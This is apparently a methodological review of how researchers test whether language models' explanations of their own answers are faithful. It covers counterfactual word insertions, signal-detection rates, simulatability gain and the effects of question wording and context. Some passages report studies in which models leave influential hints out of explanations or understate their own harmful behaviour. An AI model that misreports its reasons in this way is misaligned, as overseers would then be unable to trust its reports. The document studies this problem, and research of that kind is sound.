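Siegel and colleagues avoided most of this randomness by using temperature 0. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions, kept the 5% of edited questions that a model rated most natural, and ran the model on each edited question in a fresh context. In one example, the model had to say whether a text implied or contradicted the statement that a teacher wanted her class to enjoy a field trip. Adding "exultantly" before "enjoy" raised the probability of "contradiction" from 0% to 97%, and the explanation mentioned the added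 word. In another, adding "greyish" to the description of a building changed the answer about whether a man was outdoors, but the explanation didn't mention that word.

They measured influence by the total variation distance between the answer probabilities before and after the insertion, and also by whether the most probable answer changed. The second measure counts a shift from 49% to 51% as influence but not a shift from 1% to 49%, though such cases were rare in their data.

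Changing one feature at a time can miss a real influence. If the fourth slogan is both the shortest and the last, and either feature alone would make the model pick it, moving the slogan won't change the model's choice. An explanation that names position would then count as wrong, although position was as much a reason as brevity. Removing information has another problem, because models sometimes answer without it. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite cases in which models still predicted the sentiment of a text after all its emotional words were removed.

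### Hits, false alarms and readiness to report

Two rates summarise the two sets of marks. The hit rate $H$ is the share of influential features that the explanations report, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of uninfluential features that they report. Measuring $F$ requires cases in which the feature had no influence. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey added the representation of a concept to a model's internal activations and tested whether the model would report something unusual. The models never reported anything unusual in 100 sham trials, in which nothing was added, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

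A request can raise the hit rate simply by making the model readier to name reasons of any kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgments, separates this readiness from the ability to tell influential features from uninfluential ones. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses its simplest version for a memory task. Applied to explanations, it assumes that each feature produces an internal signal with a standard deviation of 1. The average signal is $d'/2$ for influential features and $-d'/2$ for the rest. The model reports a feature if its signal exceeds a criterion $c$, so

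$$H = \Phi(d'/2 - c), \qquad F = \Phi(-d'/2 - c),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the area under the normal curve up to that point. With $z$ as the inverse of $\Phi$, the experimenter can calculate both quantities from the observed rates:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

A higher $d'$ (d-prime, the sensitivity) means the model's reports separate the two groups better. A lower $c$ (the criterion) means it reports features more readily. With $H = 0.6$ and $F = 0.2$, $d'$ is about 1.1 and $c$ is about 0.29. If the experimenter then asks for every factor that might have played a part, and the rates rise to 0.8 and 0.4, the hit rate is 20 points higher but $d'$ is still about 1.1. Only $c$ has changed, to about −0.29. The direct question about word pairs in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment may have had a similar effect, since more people reported an influence when asked it,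 but the number who did so didn't match the number influenced.

Prompts can shift a model's criterion in this way, at least in other tasks. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI, and the prompt gave the share of AI texts as either 20% or 80%. In the 14 comparisons where the models' answers weren't almost all the same, the criterion shifted reliably in all 14 and $d'$ in only three. The paper concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and the prompt together. Each experiment on reported reasons has to check whether the same holds there.

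Estimates of $d'$ and $c$ become unreliable when the hit rate or false-alarm rate is near 0 or 1. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell word pairs they had completed themselves from pairs they had been given. The hit rate was at ceiling in every condition, so $d'$ and $c$ both depended only on the false-alarm rate, and the experiment couldn't separate sensitivity from bias. At exactly 0 or 1, $z$ is infinite. A common correction, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds half a hit to the count and one trial to the total. But 20 hits out of 20 then give $z(H) \approx 2.0$ and 100 out of 100 give 2.6, so the estimated sensitivity depends partly on the number of trials.

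### How longer explanations change the score

Atanasova and colleagues introduced the counterfactual test in 2023. Its score is the hit rate, which is how often the explanation mentions the inserted word when the insertion changed the answer. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question as its explanation, because the question always contains the inserted word. Siegel and colleagues prove that even a model that picks its answers at random can get a perfect score this way.

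The correlational counterfactual test (CCT) avoids this by including the insertions that had little or no effect. It calculates the correlation between whether the explanation mentions a word (1 or 0) and the word's measured effect on the answer probabilities. A model that repeats every inserted word earns no credit, because its mentions don't depend on the effect. Siegel and colleagues also propose a simpler version, the phi-CCT, which doesn't need the probabilities because it records only whether the top answer changed. In their experiments, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in the CCT, compared with 9% for the original counterfactual test.

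The phi-CCT also depends on how many of the tested features were influential. If $k$ is the number of influential features divided by the number of uninfluential ones, Siegel and colleagues show that

$$\phi = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(H - F)}{\sqrt{(Hk + F)\,\big((1-H)k + (1-F)\big)}}.$$

Take a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2. If influential and uninfluential features are equally common, $k = 1$ and

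$$\phi = \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{0.8 \times 1.2}} \approx 0.41.$$

In one of their datasets, which asks which of two sentences violates common sense, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. Then $k \approx 0.0142$ and

$$\phi \approx \frac{0.119 \times 0.4}{\sqrt{0.2085 \times 0.8057}} \approx 0.12.$$

The explanations identify influential insertions equally well in both cases. But only 14 of 1,000 insertions are now influential, and the explanations mention about 8 of them along with 197 that had no effect, so the correlation mostly reflects these false alarms.

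A request for longer explanations raises both rates, so it can change the score even if the model gets no better at telling influential features from the others. The table shows four invented sets of rates, all with a $d'$ of about 1.1.

| Requested explanation | Hit rate (score on the counterfactual test) | False-alarm rate | φ if half are influential | φ if 1.4% are influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
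| Very concise | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| No length given | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Comprehensive | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Very comprehensive | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

The very comprehensive explanations appear more than three times as faithful as the very concise ones on the counterfactual test, but half as faithful on the phi-CCT with rare influences. Siegel and colleagues also found that the Qwen model's concise explanations scored higher than its comprehensive ones on both correlational tests. An experimenter who compares two requests should therefore report both rates and the average length of the explanations, because a single score could reflect length alone.

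Their alternative, F-AUROC, combines results from explanations of several lengths. The experimenter requests very concise, concise, comprehensive and very comprehensive explanations, as well as explanations with no length instruction. Each type of request gives one point, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical. The score is the area under the outer boundary of these points and the two corners that correspond to mentioning nothing and mentioning everything. It runs from 0.5 for no information to 1. The four rows in the table would give 0.77, regardless of how common influential features are.

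F-AUROC also rewards a model for following the length instructions. If the model in the table ignored them and always produced rates of 0.6 and 0.2, its score would fall to 0.70. F-AUROC is meant for comparing models. It pools several requests, so it can't score any one of them. To compare two timings with it, the experimenter would have to run all the length instructions under each timing.

Siegel and colleagues applied these measures to 75 models, with the explanation either before or after the answer, and found that larger and more capable models scored higher on all of them. They caution that a capable model may reach its answer the way a person would expect, in which case a merely plausible explanation would also be correct. Such tests also need many insertions because few are influential. If 1.4% are influential, 1,000 insertions would include only 14 influential ones, and the margin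 of error on a hit rate of 0.6 would be about 26 percentage points.

### Whether an explanation helps predict other answers

Mayne and colleagues avoid coding individual reasons altogether. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar questions. Another language model, the predictor, sees a question, the model's answer and a second question that differs in one or two features, such as a patient's age. It predicts the answer to the second question, first without the explanation and then with it. Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

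$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the predictor's accuracy. For Qwen3 32B, explanations raised the accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, which is 35.6% of the way to perfect prediction. Across the 18 models the gains ranged from 11% to 37%, averaged over five predictors.

These averages include explanations that made predictions worse. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. On the dataset of such dilemmas, one Gemma model had an NSG of −30%.

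An NSG of 100% may be impossible even with perfect explanations, because the model's own answers vary. If a model gives its usual answer in 90% of runs, nobody can predict more than 90% correctly. With a baseline accuracy of 70%, the highest possible NSG is then $(0.9-0.7)/(1-0.7)$, or 67%. Mayne and colleagues estimated this cap by running two models repeatedly and calculating the accuracy of a predictor that always names the most common answer. The cap was 77.8% for Qwen3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, far above the NSGs of 35.6% and 34.9% they measured, so randomness doesn't account for most of the shortfall. Randomness could still mislead someone comparing two ways of asking for an explanation, because if one makes the model's answers more variable, the NSG can fall even though the explanations are just as good.

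The score also depends on the predictor. Explanations improved the accuracy of Qwen3 32B as a predictor by 11.9 points and that of Gemini 3 Flash, which was more accurate to begin with, by 4.8. When the model's answer stayed the same, the predictors wrongly expected it to change in 17 to 39% of cases without explanations and 12 to 20% with them. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting this tendency, which a simple warning might also have done.

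People may benefit much less from explanations than language models do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar test on yes-or-no questions. Explanations improved a weaker judge model's accuracy by about 30 points on average and a stronger one's by about 15, though the gains varied with how the researchers constructed the second question. For 28 human participants, accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The judge model's predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A high NSG with model predictors is therefore weak evidence that a request produces explanations that help people.

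### Checking an explanation in a separate session

Experimenters can test some kinds of explanation directly. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked models to edit a text just enough to reverse their own classification of it. For example, a model that had rejected a job applicant might change the applicant's biology degree to one in computer science. They then gave the model the edited text and checked whether its answer changed as intended. In other versions, the model listed or blacked out the words it needed, and it passed if it could no longer classify the text without them.

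The second classification has to take place in a new session. The original session still contains the request for an edit that produces the opposite answer, and the model may give that answer only because of the request. Madsen and colleagues also discarded texts that the model had initially misclassified. If the model had called a positive review negative and was then asked to make the review negative, it could have passed the test by returning the review unchanged.

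They found that the results depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. For the largest Llama 2 model, edits meant to reverse the model's answer passed only for film reviews, while lists of important words passed only for two other tasks. They consider a failure less informative than a pass, because another wording or another sample might have produced an explanation that passed. But a model can also pass without giving a useful explanation, by blacking out the entire text so that it is impossible to classify.

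*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) adapts the check to ordinary explanations. The model classifies a question with its explanation as supporting text, rewrites the explanation to favour another answer, and classifies the question again in a new session. If the answer changes as intended, the original explanation counts as faithful. But a model that changes its answer to match any supporting text would also pass, even if its explanation had nothing to do with how it first reached the answer.

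### When a comma changes the answer

Herrewijnen and colleagues object that tests based on edited inputs do not distinguish prompt sensitivity from unfaithfulness. The tests rely on the assumption that if an edit changes the answer, the content of the edit must have mattered. But a change in spacing or punctuation can also alter a model's answer. When "greyish" changed the answer about the man outdoors, the colour may have been irrelevant, and any extra word in that place might have had the same effect. If so, it would be a mistake to count the explanation as unfaithful for leaving out "greyish".

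One reply is that the inserted word still influenced the answer, whatever the reason, and the explanation left it out. The explanation said that the man was outdoors because he was sweeping the ground, but the input already included that detail before the insertion, when the model gave a different answer. This criticism is fair if faithfulness means naming every cause. It is less convincing if the reader wants to know which considerations the model weighed, since readers wouldn't expect those to include small features of the wording, such as commas.

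Experimenters can also measure the sensitivity. They can make edits that shouldn't matter, such as adding a comma or a neutral word, and count how often the answer changes. Suppose meaningful insertions change 1.4% of answers and neutral edits change 1.0%. About five in seven of the apparently influential insertions may then owe their effect to sensitivity alone. If explanations mention 60% of the words whose meaning mattered and 20% of the others, the measured hit rate would be

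$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.60 + 1.0 \times 0.20}{1.4} \approx 0.31.$$

The measured hit rate would be half the true one, so the objection could matter a lot when influences are rare. Larger effects are easier to defend, because a sensitivity that changes 1% of answers can explain little of the effect of a cue that changes 40%. Mayne and colleagues also used realistic differences between patients or employees instead of random words, which makes it more likely that an effect comes from the content, and they checked that rephrasing the prompt made little difference to the gain.

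The objection matters less when comparing two requests made after the same answer. Both arms then share measurements of influence, including any mistakes, so mislabelled features lower the hit rate in both. This usually makes the difference between the arms look smaller, but it can't create a difference in how often they mention a feature. This protection is lost if the request comes before the answer, because each arm then needs its own measurements.

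## Changing the wording of the question

The bakery user can ask "Why did you pick that one?", "What made you choose that one?" or "Did its place at the end of the list affect your choice?" If each question follows the same saved answer, all three are about one choice with one set of causes. An accurate model should still reply differently to some of them, because the questions don't all mean the same thing.

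| Change in wording | Example | What an accurate model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Why did you pick that one?" becomes "What made you choose that one?" | Give the same reasons equally often |
| Different question | "What could have influenced your choice?" becomes "What did influence your choice?" | Drop features that could have mattered but didn't |
| Named or presupposed cause | "Why?" becomes "Did its place at the end matter?" or "What did you like about its being last?" | Confirm that position mattered if it did, and otherwise deny it or reject the premise |
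| Instruction to look for causes | "Why?" becomes "Check the list for anything that may have swayed you, then explain your choice" | Report more of the true causes and no more false ones |

A model that always says it chose an answer for its brevity will pass any paraphrase test, even if brevity never affects its choices. A model also doesn't contradict itself if it mentions position when asked what could have influenced it but not when asked what did. If naming a cause in the question raises the false-alarm rate along with the hit rate, the model may only have become more willing to report that cause (a change in criterion), not better at telling whether the cause had an effect (a change in $d'$).

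Many requests combine several of these changes. "List every factor that could have affected you, including position" asks about possible causes, names one and tells the model to search. If the model then mentions position more often than it does after a plain "Why?", the experimenter can't tell which change caused the increase.

### What could have mattered and what did

*The Self-Report Inversion*, which an independent author published on a personal website in May 2026, compares the wordings "could" and "did". Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each estimated 30 quantities, such as the length of the Nile and the annual revenue of Costco. Each question included an anchor, a misleading number that may pull estimates towards itself. For example, Senegal has about 18 million people, but the message said some sources put the figure at 54 million. In a single reply, the model had to give its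 estimate and list anything in the message that could bias it. The list came before the estimate in half of these runs and after it in the other half. A separate call to Claude Haiku judged whether each list named the anchor.

The models named the anchor almost equally often whether the list came first (100% of lists) or last (99.4%), although the author had recorded a prediction in advance that they would name it more often when the list came first. To find out where the anchor had an effect, the author also ran each question five times with the anchor and five times without it, without asking for a list. The anchor moved the median estimate at least 15% towards itself in only 8 of the 60 question-model pairs. The models named it almost as reliably in the other 52 pairs as in those 8.

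One of four AI agents that the author used as reviewers pointed out that those replies weren't wrong, because a false figure could bias an estimate even if it didn't bias this one. The author therefore ran a new experiment in which the models had to list only what had actually changed their estimate, compared with what they would have answered otherwise. They named the anchor in 8.9% of the lists that came first and 5.0% of those that came last. They named it in 41.7% of the trials in which their estimate had moved at least 15% towards the anchor, and in 4.5% of the others.

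The last comparison suggests that models can report some real influences if the question asks for them. However, only 24 of the 360 estimates had moved, so the true rate for such trials could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 61%. That range is too narrow. Each pair contributed six trials, so the 24 may come from as few as four pairs.

The models may also have inferred the anchor's influence from the text. In 7 of the 8 pairs with a measurable effect, the median estimate was exactly the anchor. When a model copies the anchor, the match is visible in the transcript to the model and any other reader. If the list came first, it may instead have influenced the estimate, because a model that has already written that the anchor changed its estimate may then produce one to match.

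The author changed the scoring rule as well as the wording. A list counted in the first experiment if it named the anchor as a possible influence, but in the second only if it included a claim that the anchor had changed the estimate. The author later applied the old rule to a sample of 60 lists from the second experiment. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for lists that came before the estimate and the second is for lists that came after it.

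| Wording | What counted as naming the anchor | 8 pairs with a measurable effect | 52 other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Could bias" | Possible influence | 100%, 100% | 100%, 98.1% |
| "Actually changed" | Possible influence | 63%, 42% | 79%, 48% |
| "Actually changed" | Actual influence | 29.2%, 25.0% | 5.8%, 1.9% |

For lists that came first in the 52 other pairs, the new wording lowered the rate from 100% to 79%, and the stricter rule lowered it further to 5.8%, so most of the drop came from the rule. Under the old rule, the models mentioned the anchor more often where it had no measurable effect than where it had one. The author didn't apply the stricter rule to the "could bias" lists, so the results don't show how much the wording changes the number of explicit claims of influence.

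Whether the list came before or after the estimate made little difference. Under the "actually changed" wording, the gap was 3.9 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Under the "could bias" wording, both rates were so close to 100% that a real effect of order could not have shown up. The author also replaced the anchor with the phrase "Survey item 47 of 50." and asked what could bias the estimate. The models named this phrase in 24% of lists written before the estimate and 32% of those written after it, the opposite of the predicted direction. In all of these runs, though, the request was announced before the estimate, so the results don't show what the models would have reported if the question had first appeared afterward.

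Asking for a list also changed the estimates. Without the request, estimates shifted 10.4% towards the anchor on average. With the "could bias" request, they shifted 5.4% if the list came first and 3.5% if the estimate came first. When the estimate came first, the model hadn't yet written anything about bias, so the list can't have caused the reduction, but reading the request may have. The number of pairs with a shift of at least 15% fell from 8 to 5 with the list first and to 4 with the estimate first, which is a suggestive but small change. The anchor may therefore have lost its effect in some of the 8 pairs once the model had read a request. If so, the model was right to leave the anchor out of its list in those pairs.

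The page has some inconsistencies. The rates for the two groups of pairs imply an overall rate of 98.4% for lists that came last, not 99.4%. One reviewer's comment gives the number of pairs that copied the anchor as 4 instead of 7, and the introduction still describes an effect of order that the results contradict. The best-supported finding is that the "could bias" lists did not indicate whether the anchor had an effect. There is much weaker evidence that the "actually changed" lists did.

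Models may also answer one question more candidly than another. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares ways of asking models to predict their own behaviour from a description of a situation. When models were asked directly, their predictions correlated at only 0.04 with their actual behaviour and understated harmful behaviour. Asking which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour raised the correlation to 0.22. Asking about AI assistants in general also raised it, to 0.16, and removed most of the understatement. The rewording may therefore have helped mainly because the models did not have to admit to anything, and their predictions may have reflected general knowledge about AI assistants rather than knowledge of the particular model.

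### Questions that name the cause

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "What did you like about its being last?" presupposes that the model liked the slogan's position, and the model can answer without considering whether that is true. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) examines whether the words that introduce a false presupposition and the sentence around them affect how readily models accept it.

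*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models on factual questions that took false claims for granted to different degrees. At the strongest level, models with reasoning enabled failed to challenge 37 to 70% of the false claims. The researchers also read 240 responses that supported false claims, and in 57% of them the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning. A model can check a factual claim against what it learned in training, but it can't check a claim about why it picked a slogan that way. It may therefore find a false premise about its own reasons even harder to reject, though these experiments didn't test that.

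Asking a model whether something influenced its answer at least lets it say no. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, asked 11 models this kind of question. Each multiple-choice question contained a hint towards a wrong option, such as a remark that a user who is usually correct believes the answer is B. When the instructions only told the models to think step by step, their responses mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. In the next turn, Mehta asked whether they had noticed any hints, suggested answers or metadata, and whether these had influenced their reasoning. The models confirmed seeing a hint in 99.4% of trials. Mehta concludes that models notice hints and deliberately leave them out.

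The model's answer to the follow-up question doesn't show that it withheld the hint's influence from its explanation. The original question, including the hint, was still in the conversation, so the model could find the hint by rereading the question, whether or not the hint had affected its answer. A different model that had never answered the question could also have found the hint in the transcript. Showing that the model withheld the hint's influence would first require evidence that the hint influenced the answer, and even then the model may have been unable to report that influence.

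In most trials, the hint may not have influenced the answer. Across the 5,788 trials of the main experiment, models picked the hinted option only 22% of the time, and in some of those trials they might have picked it without the hint. In one example, a tag marks "General Development Plan" as the verified meaning of GDP. The model correctly answers "Gross Domestic Product" without mentioning the tag, which Mehta presents as a failure to report. But if the tag had no influence, a faithful explanation can leave it out.

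The figure of 20.7% also depends on which text the experimenter searches. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found acknowledgments of a hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Someone who reads only the final answers would therefore count many more hints as unacknowledged than someone who also reads the reasoning.

Mehta reports no false-alarm rate for the follow-up question, so it is unclear how often models would have confirmed a hint that wasn't there. The study included 220 trials without a hint, but it reports them only for a different instruction, which told models to look for hints. Mehta acknowledges that the models may have reported hints only because the question asked about them.

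The follow-up also asks two things at once: whether the model noticed a hint and whether the hint influenced it. In 382 trials of the main experiment, the model picked the hinted option without mentioning the hint. Mehta classes 317 of these as denials in the follow-up and 65 as admissions. Yet according to the confirmation rates, models failed to confirm a hint in only about 33 trials. Perhaps in most of the 317 trials the model said that it had seen the hint but denied being influenced. If so, it admitted the influence in only 17% of the 382 trials. Asking the two questions separately would avoid this ambiguity.

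*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a better control for such questions. For each question and cue, the researchers ran the model 10 times with the cue and 10 times without it. They kept the question if at least 60% of the answers given with the cue agreed with it. In some of these cases, the model usually gave the same answer without the cue, so the cue hadn't caused it. Because the answer matched the cue whether or not the cue had caused it, the model couldn't use the match to tell whether the cue had changed its answer. The cues also pointed to randomly chosen options, including correct ones, so the model couldn't rely on whether the cue was correct either.

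### Instructions to look for causes

Mehta also told the models that, before answering, they had to check the question for hints, suggested answers, tags or outside information, report anything they noticed, and state whether they would follow or ignore it. All 1,969 responses to this instruction were counted as mentioning the hint. When Mehta gave the same instruction with questions that contained no hint, 68.2% of responses were still counted as mentioning one.

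At least some of these false alarms are real. In a question about the largest mammal, one model described the well-known option "Blue Whale" as an implicit suggestion. But others may have been denials that there was a hint. Mehta's program counted any response that contained a term from a list including "hint", "metadata", "suggested" and "notice". A denial such as "I see no hint" contains one of those terms. The paper describes no step that removes denials, and nobody compared the program's results with a human reader's. The true false-alarm rate could therefore be much lower than 68.2%. The list also includes "observe" and "note that", which are common in ordinary reasoning and may have inflated the 20.7% as well.

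The instruction also changed the answers. In a smaller experiment, it lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of answers that followed the hint from 29.5% to 53.2%. The questions weren't matched between conditions, so harder questions may explain part of the change. In the anchoring study, by contrast, asking about bias reduced the anchor's effect. Mehta's instruction told the models to say whether they would follow the hint, which may have implied that following it was acceptable. Experimenters can't assume that telling a model to look for an influence will make the model resist it.

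With the ordinary instruction, the mention rate was 51.4% in this smaller experiment and 20.7% in the main one, but the two experiments used different sets of models. The choice of model mattered far more than a notice that researchers were monitoring the reasoning. In the main experiment, the rate ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 among models with at least 400 trials. The overall rate was only 1.1 points higher with the notice, a difference that could easily be chance.

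Telling a model to search for evidence can also make its explanations look better while making them less faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models edited a text to change their own classification of it. When the prompt told them to identify the evidence in the text first, their edits were smaller and closer to what people would expect, but less faithful. The paper's explanation is that the edits followed the structure of the prompt instead of the model's own reasons. In the bakery example, a model told to search the slogans for evidence may give rhymes and strong verbs as its reasons, because people look for these in a slogan, even if position decided its choice.

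### Paraphrases

The wording changes so far also changed the task or the question. Mayne and colleagues tested whether smaller changes matter. They had Qwen3 32B predict heart disease, income and breast cancer recurrence, and explain each prediction. The prompts for each subject used three introductions, which for heart disease described the model as a medical diagnosis assistant, a physician or a cardiologist. The explanations had normalized simulatability gains of 27.4%, 29.9% and 26.3%.

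Each figure has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the differences may well be due to chance. The test would have detected a very large effect, but a difference of 8 points between the second and third introductions is still plausible. The introductions came before the answers, so they may have changed some answers as well as the explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite a study in which even adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt could make a model's predictions worse.

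The test supports the claim that the average gain doesn't depend much on the role in the introduction. It provides little evidence about the reasons the explanations give. If a paraphrase made half the explanations cite position instead of brevity, and both reasons helped a predictor equally, the average gain would stay the same.

An experimenter can compare the reasons directly by having the model rank them. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) does this for models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. It uses Kendall's tau, which considers every pair of reasons and checks whether two rankings put them in the same order:

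$$\tau_K = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs in the same order, $D$ is the number in opposite orders, and there are no ties. If one explanation ranks brevity, position and sound in that order, and another ranks position above brevity, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so $\tau_K = 1/3$. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

When the model explained its decision by editing the records to change it, the paper compared the edits using a different measure of similarity. Edits for the same prediction often differed between prompts. But one prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and another included worked examples, so the prompts differed in more than wording. A paraphrase test should change only the wording of the request and compare the rankings with those from repeated runs of the original.

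A single sentence in the prompt can change the numbers considerably without overturning the main result. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tested models that can process both images and text. Each model saw only one of the two and had to predict its answer if it also had the other. The prompt included a reminder that repeating the current answer was expected if the missing input would add nothing. Removing this reminder raised the median share of predicted changes on one dataset from 10.3% to 32.0%.

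The researchers also tested three other wordings, across two models and several conditions. Actual changes exceeded predicted changes in 52 of the 64 comparisons and fell below them in only 4, so the models usually underestimated the effect of the missing input, whatever the wording. Someone using only the original prompt would have been right about the direction of the error but might have badly overestimated its size.

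### How to choose and sample wordings

An experimenter who writes only one "could" question and one "did" question can't tell whether a difference in the responses comes from those words or from something else in the two sentences. The experimenter needs several versions of each, preferably written by more than one person, and should finalize them all before anyone sees the responses. Otherwise the experimenter may unconsciously keep the wordings that produce the expected result.

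*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) describes a test of how often models abandon an answer under pressure. Two people each wrote six new versions of the message that applied the pressure. With the new versions, three models abandoned their answers 13, 22 and 29 points less often on average than with the original message. The standard deviation between versions was 8 to 13 points, and for one model the results ranged from 22 points below the original to 8 points above it. A study that used only the original message would therefore have made the models seem more susceptible to pressure than they are under most wordings.

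Suppose the rate at which explanations mention position varies similarly, with a standard deviation $\omega$ of 10 points between wordings of the same question. If the experimenter uses $W$ independently written versions of each question and spreads them evenly over the transcripts, the variance of the estimated difference is roughly

$$\frac{2\omega^2}{W} + \frac{\tau^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2}{nT}.$$

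The last two terms are the variation between transcripts and the sampling noise from the earlier example, in which 100 transcripts with one explanation per arm gave a margin of about 13 points. The margin for comparing "could" questions in general with "did" questions in general is about 31 points with one version of each question and about 17 with six. More transcripts can't reduce the first term, so with only one version of each question the margin can't fall below about 28 points.

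It usually helps to write the versions in pairs that differ in only a few words, such as "What in the list could have changed your pick?" and "What in the list did change your pick?" Anything else unusual about the sentence affects both questions, so some of its effect cancels out when the experimenter subtracts one rate from the other. Another pair might begin "Name anything about the slogans that...", and comparing the pairs then shows whether the effect depends on the rest of the sentence. A reader who doesn't know the hypothesis should check that all the "could" questions mean the same thing, and that all the "did" questions do too. The results should include the rate for each wording as well as the average, since an average can hide one wording with a very large effect.

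If a question names a suspected cause, other versions should name features that had no influence. The bakery user could ask about the slogan's position in one branch and the colour of its text in another. All four slogans are in black, so colour can't have influenced the choice. If the model says yes to both equally often, its "yes" to position is very weak evidence that position mattered. The order of the options should vary too, so that the model can't do well by always choosing the first.

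*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* avoids yes-or-no questions because small changes in wording can shift the answers sharply. Where it needs a choice, it offers two full statements. For the bakery, these could be "I would have picked this slogan in any position" and "I would have picked another slogan if this one had been second." The paper's prompts also say that finding an input irrelevant is a normal result, which makes it easier for a model to deny an influence. But such a reassurance can also affect the reply, as the paper's reminder about repeating the answer shows, so the experimenter should test the question with and without it.

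Even an unrelated question can change the internal state from which a model reports. *Don't Ask* (2026) compared models' numerical ratings of an emotional state with estimates of the same state from their internal activations. Every question, including those about length and formality, shifted the estimate on average. The ratings were more closely related to the estimate taken after the rating question itself (0.09 to 0.33 on a standardized scale) than to estimates taken after the questions about length or formality (0.01 to 0.07). A plain "Why?" is therefore not a neutral baseline for the explanation a model would give without any question, and experimenters can measure only how explanations differ between wordings.

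Researchers should score every explanation by the same rule, recording whether the explanation names the feature as an actual cause, names it only as a possible cause, denies that it mattered, or doesn't mention it. With these categories, the anchoring study could have separated the effect of its wording from the effect of its stricter scoring rule, and Mehta could have counted "I see no hint" as a denial.

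## Asking in the same conversation or in a fresh one

An experimenter can also keep the wording of a request the same and change what comes before it. Suppose the model's answer to the bakery user was, "The fourth one. It's short and easy to remember." If the user then asks why, the model can repeat from that reply that the slogan is short. Another model or a person reading the conversation could do the same. In a new conversation, the model has no earlier reply to repeat, but it may then have only general ideas about slogans to draw on.

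### Removing the conversation piece by piece

An experimenter can remove parts of the original conversation one at a time and ask the model for its reasons after each removal. The rates in the last column are invented.

| Context in which the model explains | What it lacks compared with the row above | Explanations that mention position |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up in the same conversation, with the reasoning still in context | – | 40% |
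| The same follow-up without the reasoning | Access to the reasoning | 22% |
| Fresh context that quotes the question and answer and says "You gave this answer" | The answer's place in the model's own turn | 20% |
| The same text with "Another model gave this answer" | Ownership of the answer | 19% |
| Fresh context with the question alone | Knowledge of the answer | 12% |

Mentions of position fall by 28 points from the top row to the bottom, and 18 of those points are lost when the reasoning is removed. With 100 explanations per arm, that is the only row-to-row drop that would exceed its margin of error, which is about 13 points. Measuring the 2-point drop in the next row to within 2 points would take about 3,200 explanations per arm. A higher rate of mentions isn't necessarily better, since position may not have influenced the choice.

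When answering a follow-up question in the same conversation, the model can still draw on activations it computed while choosing its answer. When a user's message quotes the answer instead, the model computes the activations at those words while reading about the choice. Quoting the answer therefore removes the activations from the original choice as well as the label marking the answer as the model's own.

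To test whether a model explains its own answer differently from one attributed to another model, the experimenter needs a request that works in both cases, such as "Give the reasons for this choice." Switching from "Why did you pick it?" to "Why did that model pick it?" would change the wording as well as whose answer it is.

If the prompt includes the question but not the original answer, the model may explain a different answer. In the earlier example, brevity appeared in 50% of the explanations for the fourth slogan but in only 42% of explanations overall, because the model sometimes picked the second slogan. Removing the answer could therefore lower the rate from 50% to 42% even if the model explained each slogan as before.

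The order in which the experimenter removes the reasoning and the attribution to the model can also matter. Attribution might make no difference once the reasoning is gone but a large difference while the model can still read it. Testing this would take two more conditions that quote both the reasoning and the answer, one attributing them to the model and the other to a different model.

### What any reader could have worked out

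Asking in a fresh context with the question alone prevents the model from inferring its reasons from its own transcript. But it may also remove the only record of those reasons, such as a remark in the hidden reasoning that the last slogan stands out. So a model that fails to name a cause in a fresh context might still have named it in the original conversation, though perhaps only because it read it there.

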